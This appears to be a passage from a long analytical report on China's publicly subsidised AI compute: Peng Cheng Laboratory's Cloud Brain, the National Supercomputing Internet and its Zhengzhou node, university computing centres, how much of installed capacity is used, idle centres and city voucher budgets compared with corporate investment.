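| | PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B | Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.3 | 21.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 51.3 | 58.5 |
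| Writing code (HumanEval) | 42.7 | 31.1 |
| Chinese school and professional knowledge (C-Eval) | 46.3 | 71.3 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 59.1 | 61.1 |

The model is unimpressive as a product. It is better than Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2 at code and competition mathematics, but worse at school mathematics and far worse on Chinese knowledge. However, the laboratory calls it fully open, which means other researchers can study how the training data affected the result. Alibaba published Qwen2's parameters without its data. A small open model may be a sensible use of public compute, because it is small enough for a university group to repeat the experiment. In January 2026 the laboratory followed it with *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, a paper on a model for mathematical reasoning.

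Peng Cheng Laboratory may be building a larger machine, Cloud Brain III. LabIndex, an anonymous website, reports in *PCL* that construction began in early 2026 and that the target is 16 EFLOPS, but the laboratory does not seem to have confirmed this.

Cloud Brain's main effect may have been on other centres. In July 2026 it won Peng Cheng, Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University a first prize in the national science and technology awards. In *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026), an article in Shenzhen's official newspaper, Xiong credits the project with leading the way for 25 AI computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan, and with supporting the training and use of more than half of China's large models. The second claim is hard to reconcile with RAND's count of fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by June 2025. It probably includes models that companies run, but did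 not train, on Ascend chips.

The US Commerce Department added Peng Cheng to its Entity List in January 2025 because it judged that the laboratory's work was likely to help the Chinese military use civilian technology. Exporters now need a licence to send the laboratory any goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. MERICS points to the laboratory's cyber range, a simulated network for security training, where the People's Liberation Army is thought to practise attacks. Researchers at Peng Cheng wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022.

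The listing affects Cloud Brain II less than it would affect a machine full of Nvidia chips, because Cloud Brain II uses Huawei chips and Huawei has been on the same list since 2019. The listing still allows joint papers, because the export rules do not cover published research. But a European university now has to check what equipment or unpublished technology a joint project would transfer, and some will decide the project is not worth the effort.

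### The science ministry's 25 platforms

Peng Cheng's machine was a single laboratory's project. In February 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology invited applications for a national set of "public computing power platforms" for AI. Sun, in *国家超算郑州中心获批筹建“嵩山”人工智能公共算力开放创新平台* (2023), reported the outcome that July: the ministry approved nine platforms and allowed another 16 to start preparing. (That makes 25, the same as the number of centres that Xiong linked to Cloud Brain, but the two groups need not be identical.)

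The ministry wanted the platforms to rely on leading AI companies, follow users' needs and provide affordable compute for research and industry. One of the 16 platforms was Songshan, in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The National Supercomputing Center there, which the ministry had approved in 2019, would run it and combine supercomputers with AI chips. Henan's universities were to use it for teaching as well as research.

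The approval gave Songshan official status, which helps a centre raise money locally and attract partners, but it did not add any machines by itself. It also gave researchers in other provinces no information about how to apply or what an hour of compute costs. The ministry's next project dealt with this problem more directly.

### The National Supercomputing Internet and Zhengzhou

China began building the National Supercomputing Internet in 2023. It connects computing centres across the country through one website, SCNet, so a researcher can open one account instead of negotiating with each centre. The site offers AI cards, supercomputer time, storage, software, models and data. Sugon, a server maker that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built much of the network. Its vice-president, Cao Zhennan, told a conference in September 2026 that more than 880 suppliers sell through the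 site, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Китайским национальным суперкомпьютерным интернетом пользуется уже 1,7 млн человек* (2026).

The network has more than 3.5 million processor cores and 250,000 accelerator cards, and more than 95% of its resources are Chinese-made, according to Cao. About 40% of the cards are at the network's core node in Zhengzhou. The node opened for trials with 30,000 chips on 5 February 2026 and reached 60,000 on 14 April, according to *China's Bold Leap* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* that the full node, with more than 100,000 cards, opened on 9 July.

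The node runs on Sugon's scaleX system, which combines several brands of domestic accelerator. It is compatible with CUDA, and engineers have already adapted more than 400 models to it, according to the technology site Kuai Keji's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026). Groups that use those models avoid most of the work of moving their software, but those with their own CUDA routines will have to test how compatible they are.

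New users get a free package of 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens of model use and 500 GB of storage. Zhao, in *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！* (2026), an article for the Chinese science news site ScienceNet, lists the other offers:

- 20 more card-hours for filling in a research profile
- 20 card-hours for each friend who joins, up to 1,000
- as many as 1,000 domestic cards and some 100 million tokens for teams that submit examples of their AI or scientific work

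Two hundred card-hours would run four cards for about two days. That would be enough to test an idea or check that a program works on domestic chips, but it is under 2% of the 11,800 card-hours in the example above. A larger project needs the team offer, but Zhao does not say how long a team may keep its 1,000 cards or how the platform chooses between teams.

The platform values the whole package at 1,000 yuan. Even if the tokens and storage were worth nothing, a card-hour would be worth at most 5 yuan, about a quarter less than the A100 rent. This is the best public evidence of the node's prices, but it is weak because a domestic card may be slower than an A100 and a company can assign any value to a gift.

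The number of registered users passed 1 million in January 2026 and was above 1.4 million in July, according to CGTN's *中国のスパコン・ネットの「心臓部」が正式運用を開始* (2026). Cao's figure for September was 1.7 million. Sign-ups ran at roughly 65,000 a month in the first half of the year and more than twice that after the free package and the rewards for inviting friends were introduced. If all 300,000 users who joined between July and September used their 200 hours, they would use 60 million card-hours, equivalent to running every card in the network for ten days.

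Cao also reported more than 300,000 tasks on an average day and over a million at peak times. Even if every task came from a different person, fewer than one in five registered users would be active on an average day. The real share must be much lower, since researchers tend to submit jobs in batches.

The results so far come mostly from scientific simulations. In October 2026 Sugon presented ten showcase projects on the Zhengzhou machine, which it calls Sugon 8000. They include a human brain simulation on the scale of 100 billion neurons, a model of the universe's evolution and a global weather forecast at one-kilometre resolution, according to WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026). Engineers have optimised more than 300 applications for the machine, and just over 20 run on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card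 AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026).

Li Bin, the machine's chief designer, told China Securities Journal (2026) that no large model can yet run on 100,000 cards, and that using so many would hardly improve a model until engineers solve some practical problems. But a leading Chinese developer has completed full training runs on about 10,000 of the machine's cards, which is CAICT's minimum for a large foundation model. Li did not name the developer, but it is evidently a company, so part of this national research machine is already used for commercial work.

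Planners probably want scientific and commercial users to share the same machines. Sugon 8000 combines scientific supercomputing with AI chips in one system, and its operators have invited companies from the start. The risk for universities is that operators will prefer one developer who needs 10,000 cards for two months to 2,500 research groups using four cards each.

Peng Cheng Laboratory takes part in the wider effort to connect machines. According to a news item on Webull (2026), Gao said in July 2026 that 70% of the country's computing resources were listed in a single real-time database for the National Data Administration. The database helps officials see where machines are idle, but it does not give researchers the right to use them.

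### University centres

Universities with enough money have built their own centres, partly to stop departments from buying separate machines. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shenzhen University both opened theirs in December 2025.

| | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhiyuan-1 | Shenzhen University Intelligent Computing Center |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 633 PFLOPS | 318 PFLOPS (FP16) |
| Storage | 13 PB | 6 PB |
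| Users | Staff and students | More than 40,000 staff and students; outside researchers on application |
| Access | Online application through the university's portal | Online application; free trial |
| First results | Analysis of deep-sea microbes; a model for diagnosing gallbladder cancer | FROGENT, a system for designing drugs |

Pandaily's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei Unveil "Zhiyuan-1"* (2025) describes the Shanghai machine as a cluster of 1,000 Ascend cards that the university and Huawei installed in less than a year. Its designers meant it to train models with 100 billion parameters on campus. Its peak speed is 633 PFLOPS, equal to about 840 Ascend 910Cs and less than a tenth of what CAICT recommends for such a model. The university could still train one by taking much longer, or by using less text, as Peng Cheng did with PanGu-α, but nobody else could use the machine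 in the meantime.

Government-subsidised compute is better suited to many small jobs. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues collected the hardware reported in papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion FP16 operations a second, equal to the peak speed of four A100s. By that measure, Zhiyuan-1 could supply about 500 typical papers at the same time, and the Shenzhen centre about 250.

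The Shenzhen centre is the more open of the two, because its free trial is available to outside researchers as well as the university's own (Shenzhen University, 2025). The university has not announced what it will charge after the trial. Hangzhou Dianzi University charges 3 yuan an hour for an A100, which suggests that a permanent service can be cheap without being free. Even a small charge discourages people from reserving cards and leaving them idle.

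Smaller universities have no such centre, so the national network matters most to them. A student at a provincial college can register for it on the same terms as one at Shanghai Jiao Tong, but has no local staff to help when a program fails on an unfamiliar chip.

### The fund with Moore Threads

In 2025 a research centre under the Ministry of Education set up a fund with Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, and a Beijing technology company. *中国高校产学研创新基金-基于国芯算力驱动AGI创新研究专项申请指南说明* (2025), the guide for applicants, lists support of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan per project, half in cash and half in equipment, software and support. The guide refers to the companies as the funders, so the state may contribute little more than its name and administration.

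A project leader should be a head of school or department, or at least an associate professor, and may submit one application. Experts then choose among the applications, favouring work with commercial prospects. Projects run for a year from 20 December 2025 and can be extended to two years at most. Teams must do the research on the supplied platform, and the funders and the university jointly own the resulting intellectual property.

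Most of the equipment on the list is for running models locally, in a robot or a classroom, rather than training them. Three of the devices each run at 50 trillion operations a second, a fraction of the speed of one data-centre card. The cluster software and the model platform may come with cloud resources, but the guide does not guarantee an amount. Several of the 17 suggested topics, such as campus networks and data security, need few or no AI chips.

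The fund is mainly a way to get lecturers and students used to Moore Threads products, which may well be worth the money to a chipmaker whose main problem is that few people know how to program its chips. For a researcher, the cash is the valuable part. If the rules allowed a team to spend the full 250,000 yuan on rented A100s, it could buy about 38,000 card-hours, enough for three projects of the size described above.

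### What researchers have, and what they have produced

Academics in China have complained of a shortage of compute for years. JW Insights' *Chinese Universities' LLM research is being held back* reported that He Lianghua, a deputy dean at Tongji University, told a forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that universities found it difficult to buy the huge amounts of compute that language models need. There seems to be no survey of how many chips Chinese academics can use, so international surveys have to stand in. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) polled 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that the typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Several complained of long waits.

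Chinese research groups may be relatively well equipped. Chen and colleagues ranked each year's papers by the hardware that their authors reported. Of China's papers, 30.4% fell in the top fifth, compared with the 20% expected if all countries were equally well equipped. This was the highest share of any country in the comparison, which is surprising after several years of export controls. However, only 38.5% of all the papers gave both the type and the number of their GPUs. Papers with an author from industry also reported much more hardware, so the Chinese figure may owe a lot to companies such as Alibaba or Tencent and little to public centres.

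In the same study, a tenfold increase in reported GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank within its topic and year. After accounting for topic, venue and team size, hardware explained less than half a percent of the differences between papers. But the study covers only papers that conferences accepted, and Hao and colleagues found that authors with more GPUs had a better chance of acceptance. It also leaves out projects that groups never started because they had no machines. Free compute probably helps most with those projects, which don't appear in citation data.

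Some state laboratories produce models as large as those of large companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, an open science model with a trillion parameters, on 4 February 2026. The model has 512 specialised parts and uses the eight most suitable for each problem, about 22 billion parameters in all, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). This reduces the computation needed for each problem, but the laboratory still needs a large cluster to train the model.

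The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence now puts more of its effort into applications and shared software such as FlagOS. In June 2026 it presented four AI agents, Zheng reported in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026). One reads heart scans and was developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, and another helps scientists from the literature search to the finished paper. Beijing's rules would let the academy recover half of a 60-million-yuan rental bill. At the A100 rate, that bill would pay for about 1,050 cards running all year, far more than most university departments could expect to get.

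Researchers can rarely connect a particular paper or model with a particular subsidy. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues examined, only 16.5% stated how many GPUs were used, and 15.3% named the country and agency that funded the work. Nvidia made all ten of the most common GPU types in these papers. The papers date from 2022 to 2024, before the Zhengzhou node and the two university centres opened, so researchers may now use more domestic chips.

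The operators could fill most of this gap by publishing which projects receive computing time and how much each one gets, as the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme does for its supercomputers. Peng Cheng Laboratory and the National Supercomputing Internet do not seem to publish anything similar. Without such a list, an outsider cannot tell what share of the card-hours went to universities and what share to companies, or how many applicants the operators turned away. The National Supercomputing Internet has completed 270 million tasks, but that count doesn't measure computing time, because a task can be a ten-second test or a month of training.

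## Keeping the centres in use

Estimates of how much of China's compute is in use range from about 30% to 71.4%. They differ mainly because some producers count cabinets with equipment in them, some count the hours of chip time that customers use, and some compare the work a chip does with its peak. A centre can have full cabinets and idle chips, so a city's claim that its centre is 70% full means little unless the city explains what it counted.

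### Racks, card-hours and chips

The official measure of use is rack occupancy, which an official glossary on the Beijing government's website defines as the number of racks in use divided by the total. Yicai gave the national figure for the end of June 2026 as 71.4% in an editorial, next to MIIT's capacity count for the same date. The figure covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and it does not show whether anyone has rented the machines in the racks. China had 14.45 million standard racks in March, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), so at the June rate about 4 million were empty. An empty rack wastes building space and cooling but no chips, which are the largest cost of an AI centre, and it adds nothing to the EFLOPS totals.

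CAICT counts card-hours instead. A July 2026 essay on Huxiu reports its estimate that Chinese centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI compute in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. This measure does account for installed machines that nobody uses, but it treats an hour on an old card the same as an hour on a new one.

CAICT's total also looks too small to cover the whole country. CAICT itself counted 788 EFLOPS of AI compute in China in June 2025. That equals 788,000 Nvidia H200s, at about 1 PFLOPS each in FP16, which would supply 6.9 billion card-hours in a year. Most cards were slower, so the actual number of cards and card-hours was higher. CAICT may have counted only centres that offer compute to others and left out the clusters that internet companies keep for themselves. If this guess is right, the national utilisation rate was higher than 36.8%, because those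 private clusters are among the busiest.

Chip utilisation is the share of a chip's possible work that it does. Inspur's research institute puts the average for Chinese AI computing centres at about 30%. Zhang Jin, who runs the solutions business of Tencent Cloud, gave a similar figure at a trade show in Shanghai in 2026 and broke it into two parts:

useful compute = rated compute × efficiency factor × load factor

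The efficiency factor is how fast the chips run when they have work, as a share of their rated speed, and Zhang puts the average at 0.6. The load factor is how fully customers' jobs occupy the chips, and it averages 0.5. An average centre rated at 1,000 PFLOPS therefore delivers 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 PFLOPS. Finding enough customers to raise the load factor to 0.8 would increase that to 480 PFLOPS. Hiring engineers who raised the efficiency factor to 0.8 instead would increase it to 400 PFLOPS.

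Zhang's efficiency factor of 0.6 is hard to reconcile with CAICT's view that 40–50% of peak speed is a good result for a training job. Either Zhang measures speed against something lower than the data-sheet peak, or 0.6 is too high. With a factor of 0.45 and the same load, the result would be under 23%. The Huxiu essay treats Inspur, Tencent and CAICT as independent sources that agree, but CAICT measured something closer to Zhang's load factor alone. The 30% figure is a rough estimate, and Inspur and Tencent have an interest in it because they sell products to centres that want to do better.

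| Measure | Figure | Producer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 71.4%, June 2026 | Official national figure | Whether the machines have users; it also mixes AI and ordinary data centres |
| Card-hours used | 36.8%, 2025 | CAICT | Differences in speed between cards, and probably many company clusters |
| Chip utilisation | About 30% | Inspur and Tencent Cloud | How they chose the centres and measured the chips |

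Guo compares the 36.8% with a forecast that only 1% of North American data-centre space will be vacant. This exaggerates the gap, because vacancy is about space, and the nearest Chinese equivalent is the 28.6% of racks that are empty. Western customers can waste chips too. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that Cast AI, which sells tools for cutting cloud bills, found average GPU utilisation of 5% among customers of the three big American clouds. Cast AI's sample is very different from Inspur's, so the two averages can't be used to rank the countries.

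Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, wants centres to measure how many cards they have installed, how many they have allocated to customers and how many are doing productive work, and he considers the last figure the real test. He would also count the days between signing a contract and running the customer's first stable job, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

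### Which centres fill up

Guo gives the most detailed breakdown by size, though without a source for each range:

| Size of centre | Reported use | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cards or more | Over 70% of racks filled; servers 25–40% used | 6–8 years to recover the investment, with a high risk of losses in the first 2–3 |
| Around 1,000 cards, leading projects | 60–85% | Very profitable |
| Around 1,000 cards, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% | Long-running losses |
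| Under 500 cards | No figure | Price wars; most lose money |

The largest clusters and the struggling state centres report almost the same utilisation, but the largest clusters tend to have long-term contracts. A customer that has reserved 10,000 cards for two years pays for them even when they are idle between experiments or waiting for data, whereas a mid-sized centre that rents by the hour earns nothing from an idle card.

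The same distinction probably explains why some companies announce very high utilisation rates. Parallel Technology, a listed firm that rents out compute, reports utilisation of 90–95%, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says almost no cards in its cloud are idle. These claims must refer to the share of cards sold or occupied, since no large training job gets near 90% of peak speed. The telecom carriers are profitable overall, and China Mobile's revenue from AI compute services rose by 130% in the first half of 2026. According to Guo, most of the idle capacity belongs to local state platforms, traditional data-centre firms and small compute companies.

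Private owners have overbuilt too. Sinnet, a listed data-centre company, opened a record 26,000 racks in 2025, filled about 60% of all its racks and lost 759 million yuan, according to the Huxiu essay.

The essay also describes a centre with about a thousand cards that costs over 30 million yuan a year to run. A thousand cards supply 8.76 million card-hours a year, so the cost of each hour that a customer uses depends heavily on how many hours the centre sells:

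| Share of hours sold | Card-hours sold (million) | Cost per card-hour sold (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| 45% | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 4.9 |

At the September 2026 A100 rent of 6.51 yuan an hour, the centre would break even by selling about 53% of its hours. The essay puts the break-even point for small western operators at 70%, which implies a rent of 4.9 yuan, close to the highest value of a domestic card-hour in the National Supercomputing Internet's free package. At that rent, a centre selling 45% of its hours, the top of Guo's range for most state projects, would lose nearly 11 million yuan a year.

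### Why idle machines do not relieve the shortage

Most of the card-hours in CAICT's count went unused, but Economic Daily, a state newspaper, reported in November 2026 that one leading model company had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of compute. The company could not simply rent the idle machines, for several reasons.

Some of the empty space cannot hold AI servers, because a cabinet of AI chips draws far more power and gives off far more heat than one of ordinary servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that older data centres were often physically unsuitable and expensive to convert, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*.

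Many of the installed chips do not suit customers' needs. Local platforms bought low-end and mid-range cards early on, before talking to customers, and large models then outgrew them, according to Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. Customers who use obscure brands also face the cost of moving their software. *Tech war* (Pan, 2024) reported experts' warnings of a glut and of mismatched GPUs in October 2024, when a government-backed consultancy counted more than 250 centres built or under construction. By mid-2026 over 500 were operating and nearly 400 more were under construction or planned, according to Liu Xihe on Huxiu.

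Distance also matters, though probably less than officials and commentators suggest. In June 2026 the west had 32.6% of China's AI compute and, by a market estimate that Guo quotes, 11% of the demand, while the east had 55.9% of the compute and 74% of the demand. Guo blames this mismatch on the delay in sending data, which can reach 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, while the most urgent uses need 5 milliseconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds is too long for a self-driving car, but a chatbot user would hardly notice it because the reply takes several seconds to write, and for training the delay to the user doesn't matter.

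Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia is a counter-example. Liu lists it with Qingyang and Zhongwei among the places that have attracted companies such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. The city had 1.2 gigawatts of data centres online in 2025. By June 2026 its operating and planned data centres came to about 12.5 gigawatts, though much of the increase has not been built. Besides cheap power, Ulanqab has strong government support and is near Beijing, so a remote county with only cheap power might not do as well.

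Demand has also shifted from training models towards running them. Centres take two or three years to build, and the planners of many now opening expected customers to train models. Guo estimates that training now accounts for only a quarter of AI compute. Training needs one large block of fast, closely connected cards for weeks. Running finished models needs many small groups of cards, and demand follows the working day. Zheng points out that without lower off-peak prices, centres run short of machines at busy hours and have idle ones at night.

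Finally, many owners don't know how to run a centre. Guo compares them to property developers who put up a hall and wait for tenants. Economic Daily describes a project whose own staff did not understand the chip's software libraries, and whose machines stayed mostly idle until the maker sent engineers to work on site. They raised utilisation to over 80%. Tencent Cloud identifies three places where such engineers can recover lost speed:

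- If the network between the cards in a training job loses one packet of data in a thousand, the cards wait for it to arrive again, and the cluster can lose about half its efficiency.
- Requests to a finished model vary in length, so they leave gaps in a card's memory. A new request may not fit even though the memory is not full.
- A model first reads the whole request and then writes the answer piece by piece. These stages strain different parts of the chip, and alternating between them leaves parts of it idle.

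Wang Yue of CAICT also lists fault recovery, and says that centres with the same hardware get noticeably different amounts of effective compute depending on how well their staff run it (United Daily News' *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026)).

### How much capacity the national network can use

The central government's main remedy is the national integrated computing network. Ideally, a customer in Shanghai would submit a job to a platform, which would find suitable free cards anywhere in the country, send the program and data there, measure the use and divide the payment among the owners. Officials have got much further with finding the cards than with the later steps:

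| Stage | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Share of AI compute at the time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under national monitoring | 1,450 | 59% | End of July 2026 |
| Connected to a separate national platform for linking compute | 362 | 14% | End of September 2026 |
| Available for dispatch through the national trial platform | 110 | 7% | End of 2025 |

The National Data Administration announced the monitoring figure in August, according to Securities Times' *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. Officials can monitor much more compute than they can dispatch, though the agency's dispatch figure, reported in Global Times, is older, and the share they can dispatch may have grown since.

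Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, described three stages for the network in July 2026. The first is a database, which now lists about 70% of the country's machines. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs among selected participants, at first only inside companies or between partners. Users may need to wait one or two decades before they can run a job without knowing or caring where it goes, China Daily reports. A card bought in 2025 will be obsolete long before then, so the full network will come too late for the centres that are losing money now.

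Incompatible chips are one obstacle to sharing work between centres. By October 2026, the network's regional nodes had linked 578 pools of compute in 31 provinces, including machines with Huawei Ascend and Hygon chips. A platform can send a whole job to one pool, but Guo warns that efficiency falls sharply if it divides the job between different makers' chips. The pools also belong to different owners, and Economic Daily notes that the country lacks a trusted way to measure use and settle accounts between them. A centre that can't be sure of payment has little reason to accept outside jobs.

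Moving data also takes time. Sending 20 terabytes of training data over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take about 44 hours. HK01 reported in August that Peng Cheng Laboratory is preparing a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou, using fibres with four channels instead of one. The link should shorten transfers, but it won't help a centre whose chips the customer can't use.

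Local dispatch platforms avoid some of these difficulties because they work over short distances and have fewer owners to satisfy. In July 2025 a platform run by INESA, a Shanghai state-owned company, connected 15 suppliers with over 18 EFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. Such a platform suits a city like Shanghai, which has many customers, but in a county with too many machines and too few customers it can only list the unused capacity.

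### Markets for spare compute and tighter approval

MIIT is also promoting what it calls compute supermarkets and compute banks. A supermarket is an online shop where suppliers post prices and customers rent by the hour or by use. United Daily News reported that the one on the ministry's China Computing Platform had over 10,000 registered firms, more than 200 suppliers and some 2,000 products in September 2026. These figures don't include card-hours sold, so they don't show whether any machines are being rented through the supermarket.

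In a compute bank, a company could deposit card-hours it does not need, then sell them or draw compute later and elsewhere. Some customers could overdraw and pay afterwards. Ying Zhiwei, a vice-president of the chipmaker Hygon, objects that such a bank needs a common unit, because card-hours on different hardware are like currencies that nobody can exchange (United Daily News). A rate based on peak speed would make four hours on an Ascend 910C worth three on an H200. Whatever the rate, a team whose program runs only on Nvidia's CUDA could not use the Ascend hours.

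The NDRC has tried to limit supply. In October 2025 it said that new large centres should go first to the clusters in the national hubs, and that local governments outside the hubs should in principle build no more large or very large data centres. The rule does not cover small centres, where Guo finds that most owners are losing money. It also does not prevent overbuilding in the hubs. Work began in July 2026 on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre in Qingyang, part of the Gansu hub. Its first phase is designed for 100,000 cards in 8,860 racks. Liu describes an unnamed western park that built halls for 100,000 domestic cards and has filled under 20% of the racks.

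MIIT plans to extend automatic monitoring to every facility, according to ET Net, a Hong Kong financial news service. This would improve on the present register, which relies on data the facilities enter themselves, and could let officials see what capacity is idle before they approve more.

Economic Daily would go further and require each new centre to have a list of uses and signed purchase agreements before approval. It also proposes that governments subsidise users instead of builders and hand badly run state centres to professional operators. The agreements would be the strongest check on a local government that wants to build, if the buyers are real. A city could easily satisfy the rule by telling another of its own companies to sign, without adding any customers. Changing the operator seems more promising for existing centres, at least those with usable chips, and the project that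 got above 80% shows how much there is to gain.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Economic Daily criticised cities that start AI projects because other cities have done so (United Daily News). On 16 October Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab and warned against blind competition and against development that ignores local conditions. On 25 November Study Times applied the warning to computing centres, writing that the difficulty lies in putting them to use, not in building them (The Korea Times).

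The article appeared a day after the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a supporter of the technology industry. Shares in the chipmaker Biren fell 24.7% in Hong Kong on the day the article appeared. The authorities named no companies in the investigation notice, so any connection with compute policy is speculation.

Study Times is concerned about the debt of local platforms, which borrow to build centres and expect the rent to repay the loans. If customers don't come, a platform must still cover the building, maintenance, electricity and depreciation, which strains its cash flow for years and may threaten its lenders. Yicai's editorial adds that these platforms financed AI centres as if they were mature infrastructure with a steady return. It says private builders allow for the risk by writing off their machines faster. This is a fair criticism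 of the financing, though Sinnet's losses show that private owners can misjudge the market too.

Hidden local debt, which local governments owe outside their published budgets, officially stood at 6.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, down from 14.3 trillion two years earlier. Much of the decline comes from replacing this debt with official bonds, which local governments still owe. If local platforms borrowed a tenth of the 4 trillion yuan that the NDRC expects the computing network to attract by 2030, the 400 billion yuan would equal about 6% of the remaining hidden debt. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to cause a national debt crisis, but a single county could still get into serious trouble. Dong'e, in Shandong, once planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan, and borrowing that much at 3.5% would mean paying over 50 million yuan a year in interest.

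Optimists expect demand to fill the centres soon. Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, according to a CAICT report summarised in Wen's *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (2026). State television put the number at over 500 trillion in June. Xie Rendong, a Tencent cloud executive, says demand is growing three times faster than supply. Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, said before the company's November results that compute was still in short supply (HK01's *騰訊季績前夕 湯道生率先曝AI最新部署 算力緊張至2026下半年*).

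Price rises support Tencent's account of scarcity, though Tencent sells compute and so has an interest in saying it is scarce. By the end of April 2026, the company had announced three rounds of price rises that year. In March, Alibaba Cloud announced increases of 5–34% for services on AI cards, including its own domestic card, although JD Cloud promised not to raise its prices and to cut some of them (United Daily News).

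Electricity use is evidence of demand that does not depend on cloud companies' statements. Internet data services used 40% more power in July 2026 than a year earlier, United Daily News reports, so demand is growing fast. National AI compute grew much faster, by 177% in the year to June. The gap between the two rates is consistent with many of the new cards standing unused, but it does not measure how many, because new chips do more work per watt and the electricity category includes ordinary websites.

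Guo's claim of a 17% national shortage, by contrast, does not support the optimists. Guo used 2,576.5 EFLOPS as the figure for demand, but IDC and Inspur published that number as a projection of China's capacity for 2026 (Global Times). MIIT had already counted 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, so by Guo's method the shortage disappeared within three months, while Tencent's executives were still describing the market as tight.

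Liu gives a more useful estimate, though also without a source, that SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 against demand for at least 4.2 million domestic ones, a shortfall of nearly 40%. If that is roughly right, developers will probably turn first to existing centres with Ascend or Nvidia cards. Some may then accept less popular chips if the owner lowers the rent and supplies engineers to make them work.

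## How much of China's AI development the subsidies pay for

Compute vouchers pay for a very small part of China's AI development. Cities' published voucher budgets total about 1.5 billion yuan a year, while the largest internet companies and the state telecom carriers are investing between 730 billion and 1,030 billion yuan in 2026. Other kinds of state support are probably larger than the vouchers but much harder to estimate. Even on generous assumptions, all the subsidies total about 35 billion yuan a year, or 5% of the lower investment figure.

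### Adding up the voucher budgets

Five cities have budgets for compute vouchers that an outsider can add together:

| City | Million yuan a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 | City announcement of 2025, probably annual |
| Shenzhen | 500 | Figure from 2024 |
| Hangzhou | 250 | 1 billion yuan over four years |
| Beijing | 100 | Figure from 2024 |
| Hohhot | 50 | Figure from 2026 |
| Total | 1,500 | |

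Shanghai often advertises 1 billion yuan, but 400 million of that is for model and data vouchers. The Beijing and Shenzhen figures come from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), which took them from a 2024 source. Beijing's 100 million yuan, paid at up to 30%, matches the Beijing E-Town development zone's scheme in size and rate. The two may well be the same scheme, so the table counts the money once. Shenzhen's figure is from before the city raised its cap per user from 3 million to 10 million yuan, so the city may now spend more.

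The table also leaves out districts and smaller cities. In Hangzhou, the districts may pay as much as the city. If districts did the same in all five places, they would add 1.5 billion yuan. Liu Xihe cites a count by Yicai's urban research institute that 119 cities name AI as a priority industry in their new five-year plans. If another 119 cities each matched Hohhot's 50 million yuan, they would add 6 billion. Together, these additions would bring the total to 9 billion yuan. The 6 billion is a high guess, because a draft in Langfang offers only 10 million and many cities have no voucher at all. Actual spending could also be below the table's 1.5 billion, since at least one city could not give away all its vouchers.

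Typical vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000 (roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million yuan at the autumn 2026 exchange rate), according to *From Vouchers to Visas* by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank. The published budgets would pay for 1,100 to 1,600 vouchers of that size. The institute judges that such vouchers can support small, specialised models or a start-up's inference costs, but not the training of large general-purpose models.

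### What the companies and carriers invest

Alibaba's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) was 50.48 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Four such quarters would total about 200 billion yuan, which matches Liu's estimate for the year.

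According to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026), Tencent spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and 81.4 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in all of 2025. The company expects quarterly spending to stay near the third-quarter level through 2027, so its total for 2026 should be close to 250 billion yuan.

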